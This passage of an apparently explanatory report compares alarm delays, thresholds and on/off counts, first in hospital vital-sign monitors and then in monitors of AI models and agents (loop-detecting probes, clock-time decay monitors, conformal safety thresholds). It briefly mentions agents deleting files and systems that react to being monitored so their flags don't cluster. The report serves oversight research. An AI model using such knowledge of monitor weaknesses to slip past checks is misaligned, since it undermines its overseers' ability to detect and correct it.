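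Görges cites a 1998 paper by Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman in which a 6-second delay halved the number of pulse-oximeter alarms. The paper's title describes the effects as theoretical, so this too is a calculation of what a delay would do, not a test of its effect on care.

### The general-ward database

Patients on general wards are less sick than those in intensive care, and each nurse looks after more of them. Continuous monitoring could therefore overwhelm the staff unless alarms are rare. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization for general care* (Welch, Kanter and colleagues, 2015) tested alarm settings on 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 ward patients at ten hospitals. The researchers worked for Sotera Wireless, which makes the monitor the patients wore.

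They first looked at the distribution of each vital sign and chose possible alarm limits near its extremes. They then counted how many alarms each combination of limit and delay would have produced. The table gives their results for low oxygen saturation, in alarms per patient per day.

| Delay | Limit 81% | Limit 83% | Limit 85% | Limit 87% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
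| 25 seconds | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 35 seconds | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 19.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

At a limit of 85%, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cuts alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day, a reduction of 44%. Each extra second removes only about 3% of the remaining alarms, whereas 20 more seconds would have removed practically all of them if low readings were independent. In the earlier formula for clustered flags, this corresponds to about a 97% chance that a low reading is followed by another one a second later. At that rate, making alarms 20 times rarer would take more than a minute and a half of additional delay, compared with one more count if flags were independent and the false-flag rate were 0.05.

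There are two likely reasons for this clustering. Oxygen saturation can't jump from one second to the next as a random error can, and the monitor reports an average of the last three seconds, so neighbouring readings share data. The table also starts at 20 seconds, after the shortest dips have ended. This would explain why, in other studies, the first few seconds of delay remove so many alarms and later seconds remove fewer.

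The best delay also depends on the vital sign. For rapid breathing, 71% of alarms would have lasted 30 seconds or less, and 95% would have ended within two minutes. Welch and colleagues therefore chose a delay of two minutes for breathing, 30 seconds for oxygen saturation (with a limit of 85%), one minute for blood pressure and 5 seconds for heart rate. Together, these settings would have produced 10.3 alarms per patient per day.

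To check this figure, they applied the same settings to 1,550 hours of data from 36 patients at another hospital, and found 10.6 alarms per patient per day. They treat the close match as validation, but the separate vital signs don't match at all well:

| Vital sign | Ten-hospital database | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Breathing rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Oxygen saturation | 3.7 | 1.3 |
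| Blood pressure | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Reported total | 10.3 | 10.6 |

Blood-pressure alarms were four times as common at the second hospital, and oxygen alarms were about a third as common. Welch and colleagues attribute the increase in blood-pressure alarms to more patients having continuous monitoring, and the decrease in oxygen alarms to improvements in the oximeter's software. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that the totals agree largely by chance. A hospital that used the database to predict only its oxygen alarms would have been wrong by a factor of nearly three.

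Welch and colleagues did not check whether any of the suppressed alarms were for events that needed treatment. Their table shows that a limit of 81% with a 40-second delay produces 48 times fewer alarms than a limit of 89% with a 20-second delay, but it does not show how many deteriorating patients the 81% setting would miss.

### Is it better to delay an alarm or loosen its limit?

Both changes reduce alarms, but a longer delay misses deep, brief drops, while a looser limit misses shallow, lasting ones. The invented episodes below show how three settings would respond.

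| Oxygen saturation | 90% limit, 15 s delay | 90% limit, 45 s delay | 85% limit, 15 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% for ten minutes | alarm after 15 s | alarm after 45 s | no alarm |
| 70% for 30 seconds | alarm after 15 s | no alarm | alarm after 15 s |
| Falls steadily from 90% by one point every 10 s | alarm after 15 s | alarm after 45 s | alarm after 65 s |
| 60% for 10 seconds, from a loose sensor | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

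Only the delay prevents the alarm from the loose sensor, because a reading of 60% is far below both the 90% and 85% limits. In a steady decline, lowering the limit to 85% also delays the alarm by 50 seconds, the time the reading takes to fall from 90% to 85%.

Lansdowne and colleagues say an episode of low blood oxygen is commonly defined as a saturation below 90% for at least a minute. Under that definition, an alarm with a 90% limit and a 45-second delay would catch every unbroken episode, though late. An 88% limit would miss any episode that stayed between 88% and 90%, however short the delay. Lengthening the delay is therefore the safer change if doctors care about lasting falls, but lowering the limit is safer if a sharp drop of half a minute can do harm.

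In Welch and colleagues' table, lowering the limit by two percentage points always removes more alarms than doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds. With an initial limit of 85% and a delay of 20 seconds, lowering the limit removes 60% of alarms, and doubling the delay removes 44%. But the two changes aren't equivalent in risk, so the larger reduction in alarms doesn't make lowering the limit the better choice.

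Jämsä and colleagues compared the two changes for three vital signs, using four weeks of alarms from operating rooms at the Women's Hospital in Helsinki. Eight monitors produced 6,571 alarms for 562 patients, or 11.7 per patient. The table shows the largest share of alarms that each change could have removed.

| Alarm | Looser limit | Removed by looser limit | Removed by 10 s more delay | Removed by both |
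|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen saturation | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low systolic blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart rate | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 82% | 55% | 97% |

The paper gives 8% instead of 82% for the looser heart-rate limit, which must be an error. In its own data, 164 of the 199 slow-heart-rate alarms began at more than 35 beats a minute, which is 82%. Also, if one change removed 8% of the alarms and the other removed 55%, the two together couldn't remove 97%. Jämsä and colleagues conclude that a delay would probably be more effective than changing the limits, but with the corrected figure this holds only for oxygen saturation.

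The figures for the looser limits are probably too high, as Jämsä and colleagues acknowledge. The figures are based on the value at the start of each alarm. A saturation that was 89% when the alarm began may have fallen to 85% a few seconds later, in which case a limit of 88% would only have delayed the alarm.

The looser limits might also be dangerous. Jämsä and colleagues cite a survey in which anaesthesiologists, on average, considered 86 mmHg and 48 beats a minute reasonable alarm limits, much higher than the proposed 75 and 35. In another survey, doctors said they would let low blood pressure last 23 seconds, and a slow heart rate 30 seconds, before intervening. Those answers fit better with a short delay than with such low limits.

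The delay does little to reduce blood pressure alarms because a standard cuff measures only once every few minutes. The monitor is unlikely to get a new reading that could clear the alarm within 10 seconds.

A monitor could combine the advantages of both settings by using shorter delays for more abnormal readings. For example, it could wait 45 seconds at 88%, 15 seconds at 84% and hardly at all below 75%. A running sum like CUSUM would shorten the delay continuously if it added more for deeper drops. Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays*, looked for patterns in alarms recorded during operations as a basis for delays that vary with the situation. Loose sensors would still be a problem, because a slipped clip can give a very low reading and so set off an alarm almost immediately.

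### A few patients cause most of the alarms

One default alarm setting can't suit every patient. Lansdowne and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration replayed 44,900 hours of oxygen readings from 962 intensive care records at a Boston hospital. They tested limits from 84% to 90% and delays from 10 to 60 seconds. Moving from a 90% limit with a 15-second delay to an 88% limit with a 25-second delay cut alarms by 62%.

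| Setting | Share of alarm load from the noisiest 10% of records | Median alarms per hour in those records |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 15 s | 57% | 4.6 |
| 88%, 25 s | 67% | 2.0 |
| 86%, 35 s | 75% | 1.0 |
| 84%, 45 s | 82% | 0.5 |

As the settings become looser, most patients stop causing alarms, and the few who still do account for a growing share of the alarms. The alarm rate also varies over time. With the 90% limit and 15-second delay, 61% of three-hour periods had no alarm, and 21% had more than one an hour. Lansdowne and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the settings to each patient and changing them during the stay.

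They found that alarms were frequent when a patient's average saturation was close to the limit, because small variations kept moving the reading across it. Naghoosi found the same flapping in simulated sensor readings. In the replay, an alarm reset as soon as the saturation rose above the limit, which is equivalent to an off count of 1. A deadband or a longer off count would have merged many of these alarms.

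Lansdowne and colleagues also argue that looser settings leave a higher proportion of important alarms. With the 90% limit and 15-second delay, 71% of alarms were for short drops, meaning those that ended within a minute of starting. With the 84% limit and 45-second delay, the share was 8.5%. Much of this difference follows from the definition of a short drop, because after a 45-second delay only drops lasting 45 to 60 seconds can set off an alarm and still count as short. The share would therefore shrink even if the delay removed important and unimportant alarms equally.

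### What happened when hospitals changed the settings?

Mammone tested a longer delay and a lower limit on patients while they were in intensive care. Two San Francisco units started with a 90% limit and a 5-second delay. After a month of baseline recording in March 2013, one unit changed to an 88% limit and a 15-second delay, and Mammone recorded both again for a month that August. The study covered 429 patients and 34,206 hours of monitoring. Daily checks found that the new settings were in use about 98% of the time.

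In the unit with the new settings, the average patient's oxygen alarms fell from 0.85 to 0.30 an hour. In the other unit they rose from 0.81 to 0.90, which was not statistically significant. The 65% fall is close to what we would expect from replay. Lansdowne and colleagues cite an earlier replay by Welch in which lowering the limit from 90% to 88% and adding a 15-second delay removed 70% of alarms.

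The effect looks smaller when calculated from Mammone's totals, however. The comparison unit had 5,536 oxygen alarms in the first month and 4,029 in the second, although it monitored patients for more hours in the second. Its alarms per monitored hour fell by 31% with no change in settings, while those in the unit with the new settings fell by 63%. That is a reduction of 46% relative to the comparison unit, compared with 68% using the patient averages. The two results differ because a patient average gives someone monitored for three hours the same weight as someone monitored for three weeks, so a few patients with short stays and frequent alarms can raise it. Mammone calls the study a randomized trial, but the new settings applied to a whole unit, so in effect it compares one unit with one other.

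Mammone concludes that the new settings "safely" reduce alarms that need no action, but the evidence for safety is weak. In the six months before the change, the unit had six emergencies in which a patient's heart stopped or breathing failed, and in the six months after, it had three. The comparison unit went from three to one. With so few events, chance could hide a substantial effect in either direction. Three events in six months are statistically compatible with an underlying rate from less than one to almost nine per six months. Mammone also counted the oxygen alarms without separating those that needed action from those that didn't, so the study doesn't show which kind the new settings removed.

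The limit and the delay changed together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. It measured alarm rates, not how quickly nurses responded. The unit also introduced a new way of preparing patients' skin and replaced its heart monitors' electrodes daily, but this did not reduce heart-rhythm alarms or the share of them that were false.

Fewer alarms may not be enough to relieve alarm fatigue. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings of heart monitors in an intensive care unit and trained the nurses, but this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. This pilot covered only one unit, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from a larger or longer programme. But along with the experience at Harlem Hospital, it is a reason not to treat a lower alarm count as proof that nurses pay more attention.

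Some research has looked at outcomes that matter more to patients. Taenzer and others, cited by Welch and colleagues, compared emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care before and after wards introduced continuous pulse oximetry. That design tests whether continuous monitoring helps, but it can't show whether a 15-second delay is better than a 30-second one because it doesn't compare different delays.

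A direct test would change only the delay, in some units and not in others, and measure response times and missed deterioration as well as alarms. None of the studies above did this. Because emergencies are rare, such a trial would need many more than two units. Replaying recordings costs less and can show whether each setting would have raised an alarm in time, but only if the recordings include the patients' later emergencies as well as their readings and alarms.

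### Which findings apply to other monitors?

A delay helps only if false or unimportant conditions usually end sooner than dangerous ones. Many drops in oxygen saturation end quickly because patients stop moving or start breathing normally again. The delays of 14, 19 or 30 seconds depend on how long such drops last and how the monitor processes its readings. The Helsinki monitors already averaged saturation over 12 seconds and waited another 5 before sounding the alarm, so the proposed 10 seconds would have been added to that. The same delay would have a different effect on a monitor that averages over 3 seconds.

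A delay doesn't improve every alarm. A pump that has run out of a drug stays empty until someone refills it, so a delay postpones the alarm without making it more reliable. An AI agent may delete a file in a single cycle, and an alarm that waits for more than one flagged cycle would miss it. Designers of other monitors should compare how long false flags and real hazards last in their own recordings before choosing a delay.

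The finding that a few patients cause most alarms probably applies outside hospitals too. In the earlier AI monitor example, nearly all the false alarms came from one task in ten. In both cases, a longer delay for everyone reduces alarms from the small group but slows the response to real hazards in all the others. It makes sense to look at the small group first, since the cause may be correctable, such as a badly placed sensor or an unsuitable limit.

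How long an alarm can be delayed also depends on how fast harm can occur. APSF (2019), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, makes this point about medical alarms, which should leave staff enough time to prevent harm. If a patient would be harmed three minutes after a problem begins, and a nurse needs two minutes to arrive and act, averaging and delay can take at most one minute combined. A faster response allows a longer delay, and an automatic response allows the longest. When harm can follow within seconds and a person has to respond, there may be no time for a delay.

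## What have tests on AI monitors shown?

In a study of language models that get stuck repeating themselves, waiting for more flags in a row did not produce earlier warnings, even when researchers lowered the score threshold to compensate. Another study found that the unit of counting matters a great deal, because a monitor whose memory fades with clock time can go from constant alarm to silence when an agent simply works more slowly. There is hardly any evidence on how AI monitors should clear an alarm, since none of the studies below compares different off counts.

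### On counts of 1, 16 and 64 tokens

A language model sometimes falls into a loop, repeating the same passage until it reaches its length limit. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested whether a monitor can warn before the loop begins. They had three models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, answer 3,630 prompts ten times each, with at most 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its labels in the test set.

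The monitors are *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at each token and give a score between 0 and 1. A *frozen* probe reads the unmodified model. An *adapted* probe is trained along with small adjustments to the model's layers that make the signal easier to read, so the text must pass through those layers a second time. Each token is one cycle, and the monitor flags any token whose score reaches a threshold.

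De Negri and colleagues compared on counts of 1, 16 and 64. For each one, they reset the threshold to the lowest value at which at most 5% of healthy answers in a separate set of recordings raised a false alarm. The table gives their results for Mistral. "Flagged" is the share of flagged tokens among the last 256 before the loop. "First alarm" is the median number of tokens from the start of the loop to the alarm.

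| Probe | Flagged, n = 1 | Flagged, n = 64 | First alarm, n = 1 | First alarm, n = 16 | First alarm, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, layer 5 | 3% | 41% | 108 | 110 | 114 |
| Adapted, layer 5 | 15% | 36% | 76 | 78 | 103 |
| Adapted, layer 11 | 22% | 45% | 44 | 48 | 80 |

With an on count of 64, the probes flagged far more tokens before the loop, but the alarm came slightly later. The same happened on Apertus, where the probes usually warned in time. For the adapted probe at layer 15, raising the on count from 1 to 64 increased the share of flagged tokens from 52% to 71%, but the median alarm came 177 tokens before the loop instead of 214.

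For example, suppose healthy answers contain isolated scores of up to 0.9 but never stay above 0.5 for three tokens in a row. To avoid false alarms, a monitor with an on count of 1 needs a threshold just above 0.9, while one with an on count of 3 can use a threshold just above 0.5. If the scores before a loop are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the first monitor flags only the fifth token and the second flags the third, fourth and fifth, but both raise the alarm at the fifth.

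With a fixed threshold, an on count of 64 would have delayed each alarm by at least 63 tokens. On Mistral, the lower threshold cut this delay by 57 tokens for the frozen probe, but by only 36 and 27 for the two adapted probes.

Longer runs would have helped much more if false flags were independent. To stay within the 5% budget, a monitor that flags healthy tokens at random can flag only about one in 10,000 with an on count of 1, but nearly 60% with an on count of 16, according to the run-length formula. The threshold could then be so low that almost any sign of a coming loop would produce an unbroken run of flags. The probes gained far less than this, presumably because neighbouring tokens get similar scores, so false flags also come in runs.

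De Negri and colleagues also tried an on count of 4 on Apertus with a stricter budget of 1%. The median alarm did not change for one probe, came 22 tokens later for another, and came 8 tokens earlier for a third, which is within the variation between training runs.

The budget had a much larger effect than the on count. This table shows the median first alarm of the frozen probes with an on count of 1.

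| Model | 1% of healthy answers | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 38 tokens after the loop began | 172 before | 253 before |
| Llama | 250 after | 137 before | 368 before |
| Mistral | 300 after | 108 after | 57 after |

Accepting more false alarms would do far more to make these probes warn earlier than adjusting the on count would. Even at a 10% false-alarm rate, Mistral's alarms come late. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the signal of a coming loop may be weak or absent in that model until the loop begins. If it is absent, no alarm rule can warn earlier. A late alarm can still be useful, because the paper counts the loop as starting when the passage that later repeats first appears. An alarm a few dozen tokens after that may come before the model has repeated anything.

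These loops are an easy case for an on count because they last so long. The median loop ran for about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens, depending on the model, and 64 tokens is about 2% of that. With a 5% budget and an on count of 1, the probes missed at most 1% of loops. The test therefore can't show how many short hazards an on count of 64 would miss. A harmful instruction or a leaked password may take up only a dozen tokens, and an on count of 64 would almost never catch it.

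Thresholds calibrated on one set of tasks also didn't carry over fully to others. On programming and medical questions from sources not used to train the probes, the same thresholds caused false alarms in fewer than 1% of healthy answers. But the share of the frozen probe's alarms that came before the loop fell from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The thresholds were too strict for the new questions, which left most of the false-alarm budget unused.

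Common measures of a monitor's quality can fail to show whether an on count will work. One such measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An answer's score is usually its highest token score. De Negri and colleagues altered a probe's scores so that only the highest score in each answer remained, and the AUROC stayed at 0.9998. With an on count of 4, the altered monitor never raised an alarm, because no answer had four high scores in a row. A designer choosing an on count therefore needs the scores for every token.

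### Averaging over a window of tokens

De Negri and colleagues also tested moving averages of the model's confidence in its next token, a signal that needs no training. A model that is repeating itself is usually very confident. The table shows how much of the loop each window length flagged on Apertus when at most 1% of healthy answers could be flagged.

| Window, in tokens | Share of the loop flagged |
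|---|---|
| 8 | 0% |
| 32 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 1.8% |
| 128 | 23% |
| 256 | 67% |
| 512 | 67% |
| 1,024 | 61% |
| 2,048 | 37% |

Short windows fail because healthy answers also contain brief stretches of very high confidence. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on these stretches flags almost nothing. Very long windows react slowly because they still include many tokens from before the loop. A window of 256 to 512 tokens works best here, but the best length depends on how long the confident stretches in healthy text last.

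Even with a good window, the confidence rule detected loops instead of predicting them. With a 5% budget, its median alarm on Apertus came 536 tokens after the loop began, whereas the frozen probe's came 172 tokens before. Confidence rises only after the model starts repeating itself, and the average takes longer to rise.

A running sum can warn very early if the designer tolerates many false alarms. De Negri and colleagues describe a detector by Duan and colleagues that scores each sentence and adds up the scores with a CUSUM. It gave 1,306 to 1,872 tokens of warning, with a false-positive rate of 24% to 34%. The two groups studied different models and defined the start of repetition differently, so these lead times don't show that a CUSUM is better than a probe with an on count of 1.

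### Should a monitor count actions or seconds?

Process engineers can easily convert seconds to cycles because their sensors usually report at a fixed rate. But the steps an AI agent takes vary widely in length. Reading a file may take a second, while running a large set of tests or waiting for a person's approval may take minutes.

*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) examined how this affects a monitor whose memory decays with elapsed time. The study used recordings of a coding agent's attempts to fix 20 software problems, each with 25 to 59 actions. The recordings had no timestamps, so Modgil replayed them with artificial gaps of 0 to 600 seconds between actions.

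The monitor keeps a score that Modgil calls "frustration". The score changes when an action matches certain rules, and otherwise fades towards a resting level with a half-life of 150 seconds. Modgil compared two ways of turning the score into an alarm. A *level trigger* fires at every action where the score is at least 0.7. A *rising-edge trigger* fires only when the score climbs to 0.7, and can't fire again until the score has fallen below 0.5, so it has a deadband.

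| Gap between actions | Recordings that reach 0.7 | Level trigger, median firings | Rising-edge trigger, range of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 s | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 s | 19 of 20 | 16 | 0–2 |
| 15 s | 14 of 20 | 4 | 0–2 |
| 30 s | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 60 s | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 150 s or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's actions are the same in every row. At gaps of up to 1 second, the level trigger turns on once and stays on for the rest of the recording. At 60 seconds, it never turns on in 19 of the 20 recordings.

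Modgil found the same pattern in a much simpler monitor, which makes the cause easier to see. It adds 0.15 to its score for each action that ends in an error, and caps the score at 1:

$$s_i = s_{i-1} \times 2^{-\Delta t/150} + 0.15\,e_i$$

Here Δt is the gap in seconds, and $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If every action failed, the score would settle at the cap or at $0.15/(1-2^{-\Delta t/150})$, whichever is lower. For a gap of 60 seconds this is 0.62, which is too low to sound the alarm. The alarm can't sound at any gap longer than about 52 seconds. With a gap of 1 second, one error in about 46 actions is enough to keep the score near 0.7. Doubling the half-life would raise the 52-second limit to 104 seconds, but it would also worsen the constant alarm at short gaps.

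A CUSUM that adds 1 for each error and subtracts 0.10 for each action ignores elapsed time. In Modgil's replays, it fired at exactly the same actions whatever the time gap. But it fired often (26 times), because the agent's error rates ranged from 9% to 64% and, with only 0.10 subtracted per action, the sum tended to keep rising in nearly every recording. Counting by action makes an alarm consistent, but the designer still has to choose suitable values.

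The rising-edge trigger fired between 0 and 3 times in every condition, including replays with irregular gaps. Modgil concludes that detecting a rise is the right approach at any speed, but the table supports this only for fast agents. The trigger removes the constant alarm but doesn't fix the silence at gaps of 30 seconds or more, where it usually doesn't fire because the score it depends on never reaches 0.7.

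Modgil measured a real agent's speed by timing five debugging runs by a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. The median gap was 1.5 seconds, 90% of gaps were at most 2.3 seconds, and the longest was 15.9 seconds. At that speed, the level trigger would be on almost constantly. Agents that use larger models or wait for approval may be much slower. Modgil cites a companion paper in which a commercial coding agent with more advanced models was slower. In that agent's shorter sessions, the monitor had too little evidence for the score to reach its maximum.

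### How far can the clock-time study be trusted?

Modgil is the study's only author and has corrected it several times. The work began with an error in an earlier paper. The replay software had set every gap to zero, so the score never faded, but the paper attributed the constant alarm to a score that rises faster than it fades.

The second version of the new study corrects three more errors:

- The original version misidentified the program that recorded the timings.
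- It reported a correlation of 0.53 between the two clock-based monitors, which turned out to reflect only that both depend on the agent's error rate.
- Its abstract claimed that real coding agents work at speeds that cause a constant alarm, although Modgil had measured only one small model on small projects.

None of these errors changes the replay results. Modgil also says that the predictions came before the results, but the evidence for this is weak. For one set of tests, the predictions file is dated four minutes before the results report, and the files weren't under version control. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because anyone can check with the formula above that a fading score can't reach 0.7 when the gaps are too long.

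The study gives no evidence that the rising-edge trigger fires when a person would want to step in. In the one recording labelled by human annotators, at least two annotators agreed on nine moments for intervention. The rising-edge trigger matched none of these. Another of Modgil's triggers matched two, but it fired so often that it would have hit some by chance. The annotators' agreement on where to intervene was only 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one recording and such inconsistent labels, this test can't show whether the trigger is poor or the target is impossible to hit.

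### Choosing the cycle

For a monitor of AI agents, the action is usually the best unit to count, because evidence and harm tend to come with actions. An on count of 3 takes about 5 seconds when actions are 1.5 seconds apart and three minutes when they are a minute apart, but the agent takes the same number of actions before the alarm in both cases. Clock time is the better unit if harm continues between actions, for instance while a program the agent started is deleting files or running up a bill.

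Many actions contain no evidence for the monitor to judge. In Modgil's recordings, between 25% and 79% of actions matched none of the rules, with a median of 52%. If an alarm treats such actions as unflagged, they reset the on counter. If 48% of actions, scattered at random, contain evidence, three in a row will all contain it only about 11% of the time. An on count of 3 would then miss most hazards even if the monitor judged every informative action correctly. One remedy is to leave the counter unchanged after an action with no evidence. Flags that are far apart can then count as consecutive, so the rule also needs a limit on how old a flag may be.

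The amount of text in each cycle also matters. De Negri and colleagues describe an earlier loop detector by Xie and colleagues, which judges a model's reasoning in chunks. It stops the model after two flagged chunks in a row if the chunks are long, or five if they are short. Requiring fewer long chunks makes sense because each contains more evidence, but the first verdict comes later because the model takes longer to finish a chunk.

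Whatever the unit, a system that reacts to being monitored may not produce its flags in runs.

### Raising the alarm at the first bad score

Without an on count, the monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* has to control false alarms through its score threshold, below which an output counts as unsafe. To set the threshold, the designer first states an acceptable risk, ε, that a safe conversation will raise an alarm. The designer then runs the monitor on N safe recordings and counts the number, k, that raise a false alarm. A threshold is acceptable if

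$$\frac{k+1}{N+1} \leq \varepsilon$$

The designer chooses the highest threshold that meets this condition, since a higher threshold catches more unsafe conversations. With 99 recordings and a risk of 5%, up to 4 recordings may raise a false alarm. With fewer than 19 recordings, no threshold meets the condition at that risk, even if none of them raises an alarm.

This method avoids the main weakness of the run-length formula because it counts alarms in whole conversations, so it doesn't matter whether the flags within a conversation cluster. The recordings must come from the same kind of conversations the monitor will later check, and the programming and medical questions in De Negri and colleagues' test show how easily this requirement can fail. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of recordings the designer might have drawn. A stricter version limits the chance of drawing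 an unlucky set, but it leads to a lower threshold and usually needs more recordings.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares this simple rule with sequential tests, which learn how safe and unsafe scores are distributed at each step and accumulate the evidence. On mathematics problems, the simple rule flagged wrong solutions after about half of their steps. The sequential tests caught more of the wrong solutions at some risk levels but raised their alarms much later. Part of this difference may arise because the study measures delay only on the failures that a monitor catches. The sequential tests could have a longer average delay even if they were as fast as the simple rule on the failures both caught, because the additional failures they caught may have been hard to spot early.

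The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of alarm rule. With an acceptable risk of about 30%, monitors that used a separate model to check each step caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions. The same rules caught about half when applied to Mistral's own confidence. A checker trained for the specific task caught nearly all harmful conversations, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than 80%.

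The study doesn't test an on count, but the same calibration would work with one. De Negri and colleagues' procedure differs only in the small correction of adding 1 to both numbers. A designer could therefore calibrate several on counts to the same risk and compare how soon each raises the alarm on recordings of real hazards.

At a fixed risk of a false alarm per conversation, the total number of false alarms grows with the number of safe conversations. A service with 10,000 safe conversations a day and a risk of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms a day. If a person has to review each alarm, the designer should set the risk based on how many alarms reviewers can handle.

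### An alarm that sounds for almost every run

Some monitors seem accurate only because most of the runs they watch fail. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) map an agent's typical activities, such as searching, editing and running code, and the order in which they occur. Their monitor for coding agents raises an alarm based on how much the agent loops through the same activities and how many different activities it has done.

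On average, the alarm came 32% of the way through a run. It caught 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct 84.3% of the time. The monitor's *lift*, the ratio of 85.9% to 84.3%, is only 1.02.

Of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail and 157 would succeed. The monitor would raise an alarm on about 805 of the failing runs and a false alarm on about 132 of the successful ones. If each alarm stopped the agent, 84% of the successful runs would end early.

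Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the high failure rate dominates their result, and that an alarm on every run would get a slightly better combined score for precision and recall (0.914 instead of 0.904). They also report that at about the same point in a run, their measurements rank a failing run above a successful one 66% of the time, so the measurements contain some information that a stricter rule might use better. The current rule raises false alarms on 84% of successful runs, compared with 5% in De Negri and colleagues' main test. A fixed limit on false alarms would have made this weakness obvious.

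### How AI monitors clear an alarm

Most of these studies examine only the first alarm, so they don't need an off count. That makes sense if the alarm stops the model or sends its work to a person. An off count would matter when the agent keeps working after an alarm, but these studies don't address how to clear the alarm in that case.

Modgil's rising-edge trigger fires at one level and becomes ready again at a lower one, but Modgil didn't vary either level. At the agent's measured speed, the lower level could hardly have made a difference. Without new evidence, the score takes about 88 seconds to fall from its maximum of 1 to below 0.7, and about 176 seconds to fall below 0.5. At 1.5 seconds per action, 176 seconds is about 115 quiet actions, nearly twice the length of the longest recording. Once the score reached its maximum, the trigger was in effect a latch that nobody could reset. This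 helps explain why it fired only once, and it means that a second, unrelated problem later in the run would have raised no new alarm.

Subaharan's group set out to build a monitor that is slow to stand down. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, simulate a hospital ward where an AI agent checks each patient every hour. A fixed formula turns vital signs into a level of concern between 0 and 1, and the agent calls for help at 0.6. The language model only writes the notes. They compared three versions:

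- one with no memory, which uses only the current hour's readings;
- one that averages, giving the current hour a weight of 0.3 and the previous average a weight of 0.7;
- one that also has momentum, and is meant to respond quickly when a patient gets worse and slowly when the patient improves.

In the researchers' simulations, memory made the level of concern change more smoothly. The largest change from one hour to the next was 0.38 on average without memory, 0.13 with averaging and 0.22 with momentum. The researchers argue that this lets staff see how long concern has been rising. But all the patients were synthetic, and the researchers don't report how many false alarms each version raised or how many deteriorating patients it missed.

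The published equations show that this smoothness can delay a call for help. Suppose a healthy patient's blood pressure, oxygen and breathing rate all become abnormal at once, which raises the hourly concern from 0 to 0.68. The version without memory calls for help in the first hour, the version with momentum in the second, and the averaging version in the seventh.

The equations also fail to produce the intended slow recovery. The momentum version uses its faster rate whenever any of three components falls. Since stability falls when a patient gets worse and urgency falls when a patient gets better, a change in vital signs in either direction triggers the faster rate. If the patient above recovers fully after a long illness, the level of concern drops from 0.68 to about 0.24 within an hour. This version takes two hours to call for help and one hour to stand down, the opposite of what its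 designers wanted. It also uses the same level for both decisions, so there is no deadband to compensate.

Subaharan and colleagues also cite a study of surgical wards with wearable sensors in which the median time to acknowledge an alert was over 100 minutes. When people respond that slowly, detecting a problem a minute later makes little difference, and reducing false alarms is probably worth more.

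De Negri and colleagues' recordings would be a good place to start testing off counts, because the loops are long and their starting points are labelled. Raising the on count from 1 to 64 and lowering the threshold to match increased the share of tokens that the frozen probe flagged during Mistral's loops, from 57% to 96%. If misses were independent, an alarm with an off count of 1 would last about 2 tokens before clearing by mistake at the 57% rate, and about 26 at the 96% rate. Misses probably cluster, as false flags seem to, so we would have to replay the recordings with different off counts to find out how long the alarm would stay on.

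## How are the counts chosen and tuned in simulation?

A designer can choose the on count by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of leaving a hazard undetected for one more cycle. Suppose a monitor has a false-flag rate of 0.05, a hit rate of 0.9 and one hazard in every 10,000 cycles. An on count of 3 minimizes expected harm if an undetected cycle is between 0.74 and 16.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. An on count of 2 is best between 16.5 and about 386 times, and a single flag is best above that. These figures assume independent flags, so they are a first guess for the designer to test in simulation or on recordings.

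### The cost rule

Let r be the number of hazards per cycle and c the cost of one undetected hazardous cycle, measured in false alarms. If c = 5, one undetected cycle does as much damage as five false alarms. The average cost per cycle is

$$K_n = \frac{1}{E_n(p)} + r\,c\,E_n(d)$$

where $E_n$ is the run-length formula from earlier. The first term is the number of false alarms per cycle, and the second is the damage done before detection. The table gives the total cost, in false alarms, over 10,000 cycles with one hazard.

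| On count n | False alarms | Mean delay | Cost, c = 0.5 | Cost, c = 5 | Cost, c = 50 | Cost, c = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.1 | 501 | 506 | 556 | 1,056 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 2.3 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 141 | 1,197 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 19.8 | 187 | 1,860 |
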